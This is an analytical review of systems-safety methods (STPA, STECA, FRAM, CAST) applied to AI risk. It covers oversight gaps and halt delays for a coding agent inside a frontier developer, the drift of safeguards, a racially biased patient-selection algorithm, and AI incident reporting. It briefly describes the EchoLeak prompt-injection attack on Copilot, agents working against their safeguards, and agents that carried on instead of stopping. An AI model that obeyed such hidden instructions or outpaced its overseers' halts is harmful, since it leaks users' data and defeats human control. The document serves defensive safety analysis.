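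Other writers use a similar comparison to argue that control would fail. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes Anthony Aguirre's example of a chief executive who runs at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. Even well-meaning staff would find ways to make decisions without the executive. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes Ajeya Cotra's example of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company. The child has formal authority but would struggle to tell good advice from bad.

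*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that required approvals can constrain even a superintelligent agent. The same delay slows a fast agent proportionally more. If a project takes people 30 days and an agent one day, a ten-day wait for approval makes the people's project a third longer but the agent's 11 times as long. The wait gives the controller time, but also gives the company a strong reason to remove the approval. The paper accepts that such limits cannot stop an agent that gets around them before anyone responds. The examples of Aguirre's executive and the required approvals lead to different conclusions mainly because they differ on whether the faster party has to wait.

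Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework applies to AI at or above human level, and accept that there may be no effective control structure for it. They suggest that modelling such a system could still help designers realise they should not build it. Designers could learn this from an analysis if every proposed remedy depended on the AI's cooperation. But an analyst who wrongly believed that the shutdown command would work would record it as a remedy and see no reason to stop the project.

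## A coding agent inside a frontier AI developer

Frontier developers also use their models to write their own software. A coding agent doing this work may have write access to the company's code, including code that trains, tests or monitors other models. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analysed such an agent with STPA and two other methods in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a way to check the written concept of a system for gaps. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to study how ordinary variation in everyday work can add up to a bad outcome.

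Their definition of loss of control is narrower than that of Barrett and colleagues, who count any operation outside the safety constraints. Under the narrower definition, people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. If a company gives its commands too late, it can therefore lose control of an agent that obeys all of them.

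Carlucci and colleagues based their hypothetical company on published safety frameworks, risk reports, laws and the "system cards" that developers release with new models. They analyzed what could still go wrong if the company already had substantial safeguards: automated monitors scan the agent's activity and people check a minority of cases, staff review code before it joins the shared codebase, and at least some agents run in restricted environments.

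### Checking a concept for gaps

*Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015), a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, introduced STECA for the earliest stage of a project, when there is too little detail for an ordinary hazard analysis. The analyst starts from a concept of operations, a plain-language description of how people will run the planned system. The analyst classifies each actor in the text as a controller, an actuator, a controlled process or a sensor, and builds a control structure from the results. The analyst then checks whether someone is responsible for every safety constraint, each control loop is complete, and controllers that share a process coordinate.

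Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, tried this on a planned American system in which aircraft follow computed paths through space and time. The concept gave air traffic controllers two goals: to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart, and to keep each aircraft on its path. These goals conflict when a second aircraft is in the way, because ordering the first back to its path would bring the two too close together. They derived a requirement that separation always takes precedence. An earlier hazard list for the system had attributed a controller's mistake to "human error", which doesn't identify anything a designer could change.

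Frontier developers don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their sources. They turned it into a model with 15 controllers and 21 rows. Each row records a control action, who performs it, what it acts on and what feedback comes back. Where the sources did not specify an element, they marked it as absent instead of guessing. Some of the rows are:

| Control action | Controller | Feedback |
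|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject code changes | Human code reviewer | The code, an AI reviewer's comments and test results |
| Investigate reported incidents | Safety oversight team | Staff reports and escalated alerts |
| Allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit | Executive safety officer | Absent |
| Maintain the policy on what the model may access | Absent | Absent |
| Pause or restrict a model that is already in use | Absent | Absent |

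The model revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Most of those in monitoring and enforcement concern whether an existing control is fast enough or has enough capacity, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the amount of code. The sources are much less specific about who sets policy and who coordinates the controllers. Three patterns stand out in these two areas.

The sources don't name anyone responsible for four control actions: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires the risk assessment and the incident reports.

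The sources describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, restricted environments and automated tests that flag dangerous code changes, but they don't specify who writes the rules these mechanisms enforce. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so if the rules loosen through many small exceptions, no one is responsible for noticing the total effect.

The executive safety officer may let staff use a new model before the audit is complete, but the sources do not name anyone who may withdraw that permission.

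The last pattern is weaker than it looks, because another row of the same model lets the safety officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. No one can pause an AI model already in use, but the first pattern already includes that gap. The gap is still important because a decision to use an AI model before its audit is much less dangerous if a particular person can quickly reverse it.

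Neither of the safety officer's two decisions has a feedback channel in the model, and these patterns don't cover that gap. In STPA's terms, the sources describe a controller with a great deal of authority but no stated way to keep its process model up to date.

### What a missing name proves

A company may have an owner for each of these tasks without saying so publicly. Some of the details could help an attacker, and others may seem too ordinary to mention. Carlucci and colleagues therefore present the gaps as findings about the public record, not about what happens inside any company.

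The model adds to the uncertainty because it merges documents from several developers. A control that only one of them describes becomes part of the generic company. A real developer could therefore have gaps that are missing from the model, as well as controls that the model doesn't include.

Later disclosures show that practice can differ from the record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model after failures that its existing tests had not caught. OpenAI then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. Someone at the company evidently had the authority to restrict a deployment, though the report's summary does not identify the role.

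Naming an owner doesn't necessarily close a gap either. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has made one of its legal entities responsible for its duties under EU law and another for those under Californian law. This identifies who answers to the regulator, but an analyst completing the control loop still needs to know which team receives the information and what that team can do in response.

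In a second pass, Carlucci and colleagues looked beyond official documents. They compared their requirements with operational research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. Each unknown becomes a specific question to put to a developer, and these questions are probably the most practical product of the STECA. Carlucci and colleagues do not report how many requirements received each mark, so it is unclear how many of the gaps the outside evidence resolved.

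### Hazard analysis in developers' frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the risk management in twelve developers' frameworks. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice in use at any of the others would have scored 54%. The assessment also found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether the company had kept its word.

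Developers have since revised their frameworks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for regular risk reports and external review of them. In an early 2026 report, Anthropic discussed its security controls and deployment safeguards as well as the properties of its models. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers.

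Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety framework in August. Most of the existing framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on risk management standards such as ISO 42001 and covers some internal use of models where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

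The clearest move towards the practice of older industries came in September, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

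A safety case can only address hazards that somebody has found, so a developer writing one also needs a way to search for hazards. Barrett and colleagues refer to an earlier STPA of a coding agent. The analyst started from a published sketch of a safety case and concluded that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

### From outdated safeguards to a late halt

For their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the company to three controllers above one controlled process:

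| Controller | Acts on | Control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Coding agent | Halt a running copy of the agent; replace its output with that of a more trusted model |
| Software engineer | Coding agent | Give instructions by chat; change permissions; halt the agent |
| Coding agent | Codebase | Write code; run commands |

The agent is a controller of the codebase and also a process that the two human controllers control. It fits the ordinary definition of a controller, unlike the network layers in DeepSTPA.

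Carlucci and colleagues concentrated on two of six losses, the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They listed eight hazards and followed one in detail, a mismatch between the safeguards and the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must always be at least adequate for the current model. If the company breaks that constraint, a second one requires it to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the existing ones can cover.

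They found 22 UCAs. The oversight team's halt command has three:

- The team does not halt the agent when it is producing harmful output.
- The team halts the agent when it is operating normally.
- The team halts the agent too late, after it has already produced harmful output.

The paper uses the late halt as an example of an outdated safeguard. Suppose a company designs its halting procedure for an agent that needs an hour to make a significant change to the code, then introduces a version that needs five minutes. The procedure works as before and no component has failed, but the halt now comes too late.

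This danger is convincing, but the entries in the analysis don't describe it well. In STPA, a UCA leads to a hazard. Here the safeguards were inadequate before anyone gave a command, so the hazard helps explain the UCA instead. The late halt fits much better with another listed hazard, that the agent works faster than the oversight process can detect a problem and intervene. The table of UCAs doesn't link the two, so an engineer who used it to look up the dangers of a fast agent would find two of the agent's own actions but not the late halt.

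The context of the UCA also needs revising. If a halt is too late whenever harmful output already exists, every halt that responds to harmful output is too late, because the team can only observe output after the agent produces it. A more useful version would be "the team halts the agent after its harmful change has reached systems that people rely on", which sets a deadline the team could meet.

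All seven control actions have an empty entry for commands that stop too soon or last too long. That makes sense for a halt, which is a single event. But replacing the agent's output continues over time, and the team could stop too early, before anyone has corrected the fault.

### How much time there is to intervene

Delay was a recognised cause of unsafe control long before anyone applied STAMP to AI. The general diagram that Fleming and Leveson used includes late feedback to the controller and late operation of the actuator. For a coding agent, an analyst can combine the delays in one condition:

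t_detect + t_decide + t_execute < t_harm

Both sides measure time from the agent's first dangerous action. The left side adds up the same three delays as in the chat-monitoring example (noticing, deciding and carrying out), and t_harm is the time until it is too late to prevent serious harm. Carlucci and colleagues' own wording of the constraint is less clear because it requires the delay in oversight to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed.

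The loss scenarios that they linked to the late halt fit into this condition:

| Part of the condition | Loss scenario |
|---|---|
| Detection | The warning waits in a queue or gets lost on its way to the team |
| Detection | The warning is buried in a large volume of routine data |
| Decision | The team sees that it should halt the agent, but the company's procedure takes too long |
| Time until harm | Automated systems pick up the harmful output before the halt |

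None of these concerns execution. The harm depends on the total delay, so an analyst has to examine that part too.

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since given a figure for the missing part. It describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system marks the job as stopped and refuses its next request for model output. The delay comes from stored authorisations, and OpenAI is working to eliminate it. If the central system fails, it refuses requests by default.

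To see how much the 35 seconds matter, compare them with the other delays. Carlucci and colleagues assumed from published accounts that a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. Suppose the reviewer then needs ten minutes to get a decision. The total is 40 minutes and 35 seconds, and an instant halt would shorten it by less than 2%. For an agent that works for hours before the interaction ends, detection could take far longer still. (The two figures come from different settings, since OpenAI's system covers research workloads such as training and evaluation, which may not include an agent that is helping an engineer.)

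A company can save much more time by letting its monitors pause a job without waiting for a person. OpenAI's monitors can do this when the risk seems high enough, 凤凰网 reports. The drawback is that more agents are halted while operating normally, which is the second UCA on the list. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an abrupt halt can leave a task half finished and the data corrupted, and that a series of false alarms can make people less willing to act on the next one.

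Fast execution also helps little if an alert doesn't lead to a decision. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures was an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

The other way to meet the condition is to increase the time until harm. Carlucci and colleagues propose that when oversight falls behind, the company should slow the agent down or hold back its output. In their model, the monitor's risk score can arrive after a reviewer has already accepted the code. If the company waited for the score before accepting any change, a slow monitor would delay the software rather than let a dangerous change through unassessed. This rule would not help with commands that take effect immediately, so the company would need to restrict those separately.

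### Safeguards that weaken in ordinary use

FRAM starts from a different idea of how accidents happen. Hollnagel (2018) argues in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* that things go well and go wrong for much the same reasons. Instructions never cover every situation, so people constantly adjust their work to the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments are approximate but usually good enough. Sometimes several coincide and reinforce one another. Hollnagel compares this to resonance, in which small repeated pushes produce a large swing.

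Hollnagel teaches the method using the example of making a cup of instant noodles. If the water is slightly too cool or the cook waits slightly less than recommended, the noodles are probably still fine. If both happen, the noodles may be hard, even though neither step went wrong enough to be worth reporting.

The analyst first lists the functions, which are the activities needed to get something done. Each function can have six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, controls, and time limits. When the output of one function is an aspect of another, the two are coupled. The analyst then considers how much each output varies in practice and how the variations could combine.

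Carlucci and colleagues described the company as six functions. Engineers develop software with the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated checks accept changes, and monitors and analysts oversee the agent. Two background functions provide the infrastructure and set the policies. The policies affect all of the first four functions, so loosening them loosens every safeguard at once.

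The FRAM produced four patterns. The countermeasures in the last column are illustrations and do not come from the analysis.

| Pattern | What happens | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Exceptions accumulate, staff drop checks that seem unproductive, and the same reviewers face more and more code | Review all the safeguards together at fixed intervals |
| Model replacement | The company introduces a new model while its oversight is still calibrated for the old one | Test the safeguards again before staff get the new model |
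| Saturated codebase | The agent's own code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard for judging its later work | Keep a set of tests that people write independently |
| Anchored review | Reviewers read the agent's explanation with its code and tend to confirm it | Have reviewers form a view of the code first |

In all four, oversight drifts below the level the organisation believes it has, without anyone deciding to reduce it. The drift can be quick, since replacing a model creates the gap immediately and anchoring can affect even the first review.

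Correlated drift is worse than it seems from inside any one team. Suppose three teams each run an independent safeguard that misses 10% of problems. One problem in 1,000 gets past all three. If each team relaxes its safeguard until it misses 20%, eight in 1,000 get past, so the company misses eight times as many problems although each team has only doubled its own miss rate.

### Why the STPA did not produce these patterns

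This is partly because an STPA table covers control actions one at a time. An engineer's decision to grant one more exception may be safe in any context the analyst is likely to think of. The danger comes from how it combines with other people's decisions over several months, and none of the four types of unsafe control action prompts the analyst to look for such combinations.

The simplified control structure is at least as important. STECA's model of the company had 15 controllers, but the STPA kept only three, and none of them sets policy or decides when staff receive a new model. Without such a controller, the analyst's table has no row for the relevant UCAs. With one, the analyst can cover model replacement by writing "the policy owner gives engineers a new model when nobody has tested the monitoring on it", which is much like releasing a retrained image model with an untested filter.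 Correlated drift could become "the policy owner approves an exception when staff have relaxed other safeguards since the last joint review". STPA can therefore express these dangers, though FRAM helped Carlucci and colleagues to think of them.

The STPA also partly captured drift. In one of its loss scenarios, a controller stops checking the agent's work because the work has been good so far. In another, a controller stops responding to warning signs because so many have turned out to be harmless. Both scenarios describe a single controller whose standards slip. FRAM adds that several controllers under the same pressure will probably slip in the same direction.

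Carlucci and colleagues ran the three methods in parallel but recommend that future work start with STECA, then use STPA, then FRAM. That order would have helped here. The STECA had already shown that nobody was named as the author of the policies, and carrying this finding into the STPA would have given an analyst a reason to add a policy owner to the control structure.

### What public documents cannot settle

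The lack of inside information limits FRAM more than the other methods. Hollnagel distinguishes work as managers imagine it from work as people do it, and he designed FRAM mainly for the second. Carlucci and colleagues had only published descriptions, which mostly show work as managers imagine it. Reviewers at a real company might be more careless than its documents suggest, or they might have useful habits that no document mentions. No one has confirmed that any of the four patterns is occurring anywhere.

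They also had to depart from FRAM's usual assumption that technology is predictable and people are variable. A coding agent varies from one task to the next as people do, but works at the speed of a machine.

FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions. If an agent deliberately worked against its safeguards, that assumption would fail, and the four patterns would not describe the danger. STPA does not depend on this assumption, because a UCA is unsafe whatever the reason for it. The FRAM results therefore cover honest mistakes and gradual neglect, and a developer worried about a hostile agent also needs another analysis. Carlucci and colleagues also report discarding two candidate patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it was only ordinary software quality management. Few published analyses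 report what they discarded.

Different analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this as normal for such methods, but reply that readers can inspect each judgement. That is some help, because anyone can check the table and see that the late halt isn't linked to the hazard about speed. But readers can't inspect what the table omits. A second team working independently from the same sources would have given some idea of how much the first had left out.

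The use of a language model introduced another source of omissions. The model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, and a separate instance grouped them into 35 general types. Carlucci and colleagues report that the scenarios were independently verified, but, as with the drafts that worry Siddique, checking the listed scenarios does not reveal missing ones. They describe the result as a set of candidates, not a complete list.

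They did not rank their findings. Ranking them would require data on how often each problem occurs, and estimates published without that data would look more precise than they are. This is reasonable, but it leaves a safety team with 22 unsafe control actions, 35 types of loss scenario, four patterns and about 50 gaps, and no indication of where to start.

The case for using the methods rests on the claim that testing the model alone would have produced none of the findings. That is true almost by definition, because a test of a model's abilities cannot show who approves exceptions to the access policy. A harder comparison would be with the developers' own risk reports, which already discuss safeguards and which Carlucci and colleagues used as sources. The analysis would then have to identify dangers that the people who wrote those reports had overlooked.

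Developers hold the data that could decide the matter. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring the time from alert to intervention, the amount of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to access rules. They propose that developers publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, since some of the figures could help an attacker. If an auditor found that code volume had tripled while the number of reviewers stayed the same, and that most exceptions were over a year old, this would be good evidence of correlated drift, even if the company had not yet had an incident.

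## A patient-selection algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients

In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute applied CAST to an algorithm that chose patients for extra medical care. Their analysis was retrospective, whereas those described so far were meant to find dangers in advance.

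Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed that one widely used algorithm of this kind gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

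### How cost came to stand in for need

Obermeyer and colleagues had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of their care the following year. It did not use race as an input. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically became candidates for the programme. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

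The score predicted costs similarly for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Their health differed much more. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

Both findings hold because care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but transport, work or childcare may have kept some people from seeking care, and discrimination and mistrust of doctors may have contributed. Suppose treating one condition costs $2,000 a year for patients with easy access to care and $1,500 for patients with poor access. Treating someone with four conditions and poor access then costs $6,000,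 the same as treating someone with three conditions and easy access, so an algorithm that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the gap by simulation. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no algorithm has access to in advance, so 46.5% is more a measure of the disparity than a realistic target.

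They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
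| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### The loss and the control structure

For the first part of CAST, Walsh and Schulker listed one loss, which was death or injury. The hazard was that the system did not enrol high-risk patients in the programme, and the safety constraint was that it must enrol them. They then traced the events from the creation of the programmes, which had limited places, through the choice of cost as the label and the hospitals' use of the scores, to the discovery of the disparity.

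This loss is inferred, because Obermeyer and colleagues compared how sick the patients were but did not measure what happened to those the programme left out. Some of those patients probably came to harm, since health systems widely regard these programmes as effective, but there is no particular injury to investigate.

The hospital also can't meet the constraint while places are limited. A better label would change which high-risk patients miss out, but some still would. The hospital could meet a constraint such as "the programme must not admit a patient while passing over a sicker one". This version would also make the disparity a breach, whereas the original wording doesn't distinguish a shortage of places from an unfair way of filling them.

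The second part is the control structure, in which administrators approve or reject the model and machine learning engineers train it on past claims. The model enrols some patients and refers others to doctors, who decide whether to enrol them. Both the model and the doctors receive clinical data about the patients.

### What each controller did, and why

The third part of CAST asks why each controller's actions seemed right at the time. Walsh and Schulker's answers are short:

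| Controller | Responsibility | Role in the loss | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect substitute for need | They could not see how the model worked and had no feedback on its effectiveness in use |
| Engineers | Create a model that distributes resources effectively | Chose the imperfect substitute | They knew too little about the medical and social context, had no better measure of need, and had no feedback from use |
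| Model | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of these patients | It predicted future claims instead of future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of these patients | The model made some assignments automatically, and the doctors trusted it and had a similar bias |

The model's row shows that analysts can sometimes identify the cause of a learned component's behaviour without understanding its internal workings. The model learned its own rule for turning claims into a score, but people chose the label it was trained to predict. The wrong choice of label explains the pattern across thousands of patients, but not why a particular patient scored low.

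The reasons given for the engineers' choice are less convincing. The manufacturer later removed most of the bias by changing the label while keeping its existing data and training process, which is hard to explain if the engineers had no better measure of need. Walsh and Schulker themselves recommend a different label.

Obermeyer and colleagues offer a better explanation. One purpose of the programmes is to reduce costs, so predicting cost was a reasonable choice, and it was also the usual one in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. An engineer who used a different label could have produced a fairer algorithm that looked worse in the comparison. CAST should bring out this kind of pressure, but the control structure omits the Society of Actuaries, the manufacturer's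 managers, the insurers and whoever decided how many places the programme could afford.

### Flaws in the structure and the four recommendations

In the fourth part, Walsh and Schulker identify three flaws in the structure as a whole.

The model had too much authority because its scores determined which patients were considered for the programme. A patient below the 55th percentile never reached a doctor for review. Obermeyer and colleagues say that the system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, not that these patients joined automatically. This group makes up about 3% of the sample, but only 1.3% of the sample was in the programme, so more than half of the group must have stayed out, whether because of a doctor's decision, the eligibility rules or something else.

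**Nobody receives feedback on how the model performs in use.** Walsh and Schulker suggest monitoring the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients. Comparing predicted with actual costs would not have revealed the disparity, because the model predicted costs accurately, with little difference between Black and White patients. The average number of conditions across all enrolled patients would not reveal it either, so the hospital would have to compare Black and White patients with similar scores.

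The people involved don't share what they know. Administrators and doctors don't know how the model assigns its scores, and the engineers lack the doctors' knowledge of patients and their circumstances.

The last part of CAST is the improvement programme, for which Walsh and Schulker make four recommendations:

1. Include medical experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the algorithm.
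2. Train the model on a different label, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
3. Collect the algorithm's decisions and publish them without identifying patients.
4. Explore other ways of dividing the work between the model and the doctors.

The number of chronic conditions could serve as a new label or as a check on the model in use, but a hospital that used it for both could repeat the original mistake. If doctors diagnosed fewer conditions in patients who seldom visit them, the model would underestimate these patients' needs, and the check would miss the error because it relied on the same diagnoses. *Unsafe at any AUC* raises a related concern about STAMP, that an analysis can substitute proxies for the things that matter. A hospital would do better to check against measures that the model was not trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood pressure, blood sugar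 and other test results in this way, although these too are missing for people who never have the tests.

The recommendations don't specify who should carry them out or set a date for checking the results, both of which CAST calls for. The third recommendation would be hard to assign because the hospital holds the enrolment data but the manufacturer controls the label.

### What CAST added

Obermeyer and colleagues had already found the badly chosen label, explained why it was harmful and tested a replacement. They also noted that choosing a good label takes a deep understanding of the field, and that doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. The first recommendation is close to their advice, and the second repeats their remedy almost exactly.

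CAST extended the diagnosis from a fault in the model to questions about the organisation. The manufacturer can correct this algorithm by changing the label, but the hospital may approve the next one with as little information. The recommendations on publishing decisions and dividing the work differently would also apply to an algorithm with a different fault. These are useful additions, though a reader of the original study might have thought of them without CAST. Walsh and Schulker did not compare their results with another method's.

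Interviews would have made the analysis more valuable by adding evidence that a statistical study can't provide. An investigator could ask the administrators what the manufacturer told them about the label, or ask the doctors whether they had noticed very sick patients with low scores. Walsh and Schulker report no such interviews, so their explanations of each controller's behaviour are best read as plausible hypotheses.

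### Doctors who approve the model's choices

Walsh and Schulker conclude that a human in the loop does not eliminate risk. They consider several ways to let the model advise while a doctor decides. The model could recommend patients, give the doctor a score, point out risk factors, or audit the doctor's own decisions. They warn that none of these will work if the doctors have the same bias as the model.

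The 2019 study offers some evidence, because doctors already took part in enrolment. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who joined the programme with those whom other rules would have selected for the same number of places:

| How the programme fills its places | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
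| The sickest by prediction among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| The sickest by prediction in the whole sample | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Actual enrolment barely differed from a random draw among patients with similar scores, and the difference in the share of Black patients could easily be due to chance. The third row shows that choosing the sickest patients at each score level would have closed most of the gap between the random draw and the last row, even with the biased score still in use.

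So human review could have corrected much of the bias but didn't. The figures do not show that the doctors themselves were biased. The result would be much the same if they simply trusted the score, or if they chose patients for reasons the data doesn't record, such as willingness to take part. Eligibility rules also affected enrolment, for example by excluding people in nursing homes.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the doctors trusted the score too much, the hospital could have them assess each patient before seeing the score. If the doctors shared the model's bias, this would achieve little, and a separate prediction of the patient's health might help more. Using the existing model to audit the doctors could make matters worse, because it would flag a doctor who enrolled a very sick patient with low past costs.

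### One hundred incidents

Walsh and Schulker took the case from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. They also reviewed 100 of its incidents that involved tangible harm or a near miss and sorted them into seven losses and 14 hazards.

The most common losses were death or injury and property damage. They occurred mainly with mobile systems, where the usual hazard was failure to keep a minimum separation from people or objects, as in the fatal Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe. The delivery drone in *RL-STPA* had almost the same hazard. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common, mostly where software supported decisions by courts, employers or social services. There, the usual hazards were the system imposing a sanction or withholding a benefit.

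Walsh and Schulker conclude that none of the losses or hazards is specific to AI, though the unsafe control actions, scenarios and solutions may be. This partly follows from the method, since hazards in STAMP should not mention components. The conclusion is still useful in practice, because an analyst can start from hazards that engineers and courts already know and concentrate on what is new about the causes.

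The counts are a less reliable measure of how common each harm is, because the database depends on what journalists and volunteers report, and a car crash is easier to notice than a patient who is never invited to a programme. Walsh and Schulker also left out incidents whose only harm was intangible, so an analyst who copied the seven losses would have an incomplete list.

### What public incident records leave out

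The care-management case is unusually well documented. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, and data on the patients' later health. A full CAST would still need much more information about the people involved, so the examples in the table are illustrations.

| Part of CAST | Information investigators need | Example from the care-management case |
|---|---|---|
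| Basic information | The exact version of the system and a record of what it did | Each year's scores and enrolments |
| Control structure | Who could approve, change or stop the system | Who could move the 97th percentile threshold |
| Each controller | What people knew and what pressures they faced | What administrators knew about the label when they approved the model |
| Structural flaws | How information and warnings travelled, and what changed over time | Whether a doctor's complaint about low scores reached the manufacturer |
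| Improvement programme | What each organisation changed, and with what effect | Who joined the programme after the label changed |

For most incidents, even the first row is hard to fill in. The AI Incident Database draws on news articles and public submissions, and outsiders rarely know the exact causes. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) therefore had experts infer the likely technical causes from each system's purpose and methods. This is a sensible way to look for patterns across many incidents, but an inferred cause is a weak basis for redesigning a particular system.

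*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as training data and the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task, tools and information the agent received; and cognitive errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. According to the paper, investigators need logs of all the agent's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system and its changes, and details of each tool to tell these causes apart.

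EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the problem. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Public notices described the attack but not why it worked. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request, which in STAMP's terms would be a wrong process model, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, which would be an inadequate control algorithm. The model's written reasoning might help distinguish the two, but Ezell and colleagues note that such reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

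Companies also delete logs. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that nothing would be kept. Thirty days may be long enough to investigate a deleted database, but it would not have been enough for the care-management case, where the harm became visible only when researchers compared thousands of patients over several years.

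This framework examines the agent in more detail than CAST normally would, but covers much less of the organisation. The records that Ezell and colleagues ask for would show that a developer changed an agent's training, but not who approved the change or what warnings they had received. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) address part of this gap in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They want organisations to preserve documents on safeguards and assumed risks, on who oversees the system, and on how staff approve changes and escalate problems. An investigator could build much of a control structure from these documents.

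Official reporting forms require different amounts of detail about causes. The European Commission's template starts with what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause for the final report. The OECD's framework separates direct causes from contributing factors and offers categories such as overreliance and human error. By CAST's standards, both approaches could end an investigation too early, at a single root cause or a person's error. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, so investigators can rarely study failures that someone caught in time.

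### Incidents involving AI agents

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a CAST analysis of an incident involving an AI agent. The nearest recent example is *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, in which Barroso (2026), a Google engineer, applied CAST to an incident where Google Maps displayed wrong names for some American cities. That incident concerned a dataset that had passed evaluation, not an agent.

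Existing records would support only part of such an analysis. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 records of agent incidents. According to thirteen of them, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help, while five contain no information about stopping. In another case, the agent tried to stop, but the software running it did not carry out the stop. An investigator with a record of only the outcome would have blamed the agent's decision instead of the software's failure to carry it out.

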